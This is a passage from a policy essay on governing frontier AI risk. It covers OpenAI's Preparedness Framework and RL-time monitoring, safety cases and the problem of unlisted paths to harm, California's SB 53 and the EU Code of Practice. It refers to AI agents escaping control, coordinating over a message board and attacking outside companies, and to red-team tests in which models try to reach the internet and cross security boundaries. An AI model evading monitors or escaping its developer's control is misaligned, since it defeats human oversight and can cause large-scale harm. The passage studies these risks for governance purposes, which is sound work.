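On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". That is hard to reconcile with a rule of tracking only dangers whose path someone can identify.

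The company changed its practice without waiting for the new text. It now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. It is a general safeguard because it can catch misbehaviour that nobody listed, if the monitor recognises it as such.

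OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model for finding security flaws "critical", as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. It is not known whether the rewritten framework will keep the five criteria.

### How a safety case moves the burden of proof

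Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun to use a different kind of rule, based on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

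Under the five criteria, a danger gets a threshold only after someone has identified a path to harm, so work continues if nobody does. A developer that needs a safety case has to stop work unless it can show that the system is safe enough, so the same uncertainty favours caution rather than the developer.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed such a requirement for training as well as release in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced,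 along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

#### Why the list of paths returns

The 2025 framework suggested several kinds of claim that a developer could make in a safety case for the escape example: that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions which rule out the harm, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no channel through which to act. Each claim closes some paths, but to conclude that the whole system is safe, the developer also needs reason to think that no important path remains open.

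The first step in the instructions for such documents is usually to list the risks. OpenAI tells its staff to identify the ways a deployment could cause severe harm and to match each with safeguards. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that first identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and then explains how the company has reduced them. An unidentified path gets no safeguard and is left out of the argument. This is the completeness problem again, except that an omission now makes the developer's own argument unsound.

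A hypothetical example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a developer lists ten paths and is 99% confident that each is closed. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all ten are closed is about 90%. If there is also a 5% chance that an unlisted path is open, the chance that every path is closed drops to 86%. Raising the confidence in each listed path to 99.9% increases that chance to 94%, but further work on those ten paths can't raise it above 95%.

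Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the listed hazards open and about 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The required people had signed the safety case, but nobody had used it to look for reasons to stop flying.

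A developer can reduce its dependence on the list by making claims that cover many paths at once. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which blocks every path that needs the internet, including those nobody has thought of. The claim that the models can't reach the internet still needs support, because there may be ways out that aren't on the list. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The last test covers what the July agents did with their message board.

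At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide the case, and a board committee oversees them. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its internal models, data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company statement that this would help them find "failures we may not have anticipated". Outsiders improve the list only if they search differently from the company. They also need enough influence to delay a training run when they find something.

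OpenAI now wants other developers to accept a similar burden. On 30 November it proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that monitoring would come first, with developers having to show that they can observe a system's behaviour well enough. This is a narrower requirement than proving that a system is safe, and easier to check, but a developer could observe a system closely without understanding which of its actions were dangerous.

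### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two results: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

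- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's numerical thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the definition also requires at least one of the listed acts, so it excludes a disaster that involves none of them, however many people it kills.

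"Foreseeable" is a weaker condition than an identified path. In negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected something of that general kind, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events. If courts read SB 53 this way, a developer that could foresee an agent attacking outside companies would still have its duties even if it had not foreseen the message board. The act does not define "foreseeable", so courts may have to decide what it means and whether an outcome-based argument, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, makes a harm foreseeable.

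The word "foreseeable" can give lawyers another reason to keep dangers out of writing, because a company that has written down a path to harm can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Judging developers by what they should have foreseen, rather than what they did foresee, would weaken that incentive.

Example A fits the definition easily, and so does example B if the escaped agents cause a large enough disaster. The words "single incident" exclude example C and many smaller harms that add up. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, the act could cover the cyberattack that finally brings down a society, but not the years of damage that weakened it beforehand.

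In November, California also sued OpenAI over incidents that had already happened. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. A case about past conduct may not require anyone to trace a path from that conduct to a catastrophe.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to do so. OpenAI signed it and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act by other means.

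Signatories first identify the systemic risks that a model could pose. They must always include the four that OpenAI's governance framework covers, and must also consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They develop scenarios for each identified risk, then carry out risk modelling, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways through which the risk might become real.

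OpenAI's 2025 criteria require an identifiable path before a danger can become a Tracked Category. Under the Code, a developer that recognises a risk must then do the research to work out its paths, and for the four compulsory risks it can't avoid this duty by saying that it sees none. A developer could still respond with a thin scenario, since the Code leaves the number and detail of scenarios largely to the developer's judgement, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office.

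The Code also covers a wider range of diffuse harms and has no single-incident rule. It treats effects that compound or are hard to reverse as signs of a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI's last criterion would exclude a slow harm that people might still repair. Its examples of other risks include the concentration of power and threats to democratic processes, public mental health and economic security. Several of these are parts of example C.

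| Rule | Role of the path | A: biological attack | B: escape of agents | C: gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Condition for a Tracked Category | Covered | Partly, through cybersecurity and self-improvement | Not covered |
| Meta's 2026 framework | Condition, but the path may end where control fails | Covered | Covered where evaluation or monitoring fails | Loss of oversight listed for research |
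| OpenAI's governance framework | Part of the company's risk modelling | Covered | Covered, with exploratory levels | Manipulation only |
| SB 53 | The harm must be foreseeable | Covered | Covered | Only a single final incident |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must model it | Covered | Covered | Manipulation, and other parts if the developer identifies them |

Even the Code does not easily cover all of example C. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities of general-purpose models, so a developer could argue that job losses don't qualify because they come from employers' decisions and from much simpler software. The assessment also covers only one developer's model at a time. Suppose forty developers' models each added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance that a society suffers some irreversible loss. Each developer could reasonably call its contribution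 acceptable, but the total chance would rise by about four percentage points.

Pollution law deals with this problem by limiting the total as well as each factory's share. There is no agreed measure of human influence that a regulator could limit in the same way. Governments can still act on individual steps of example C through existing laws that cover whoever takes them. An election authority can regulate covert campaigns, a competition authority can stop a merger that concentrates power, and a ministry can require its own offices to keep enough trained staff to work without the model.
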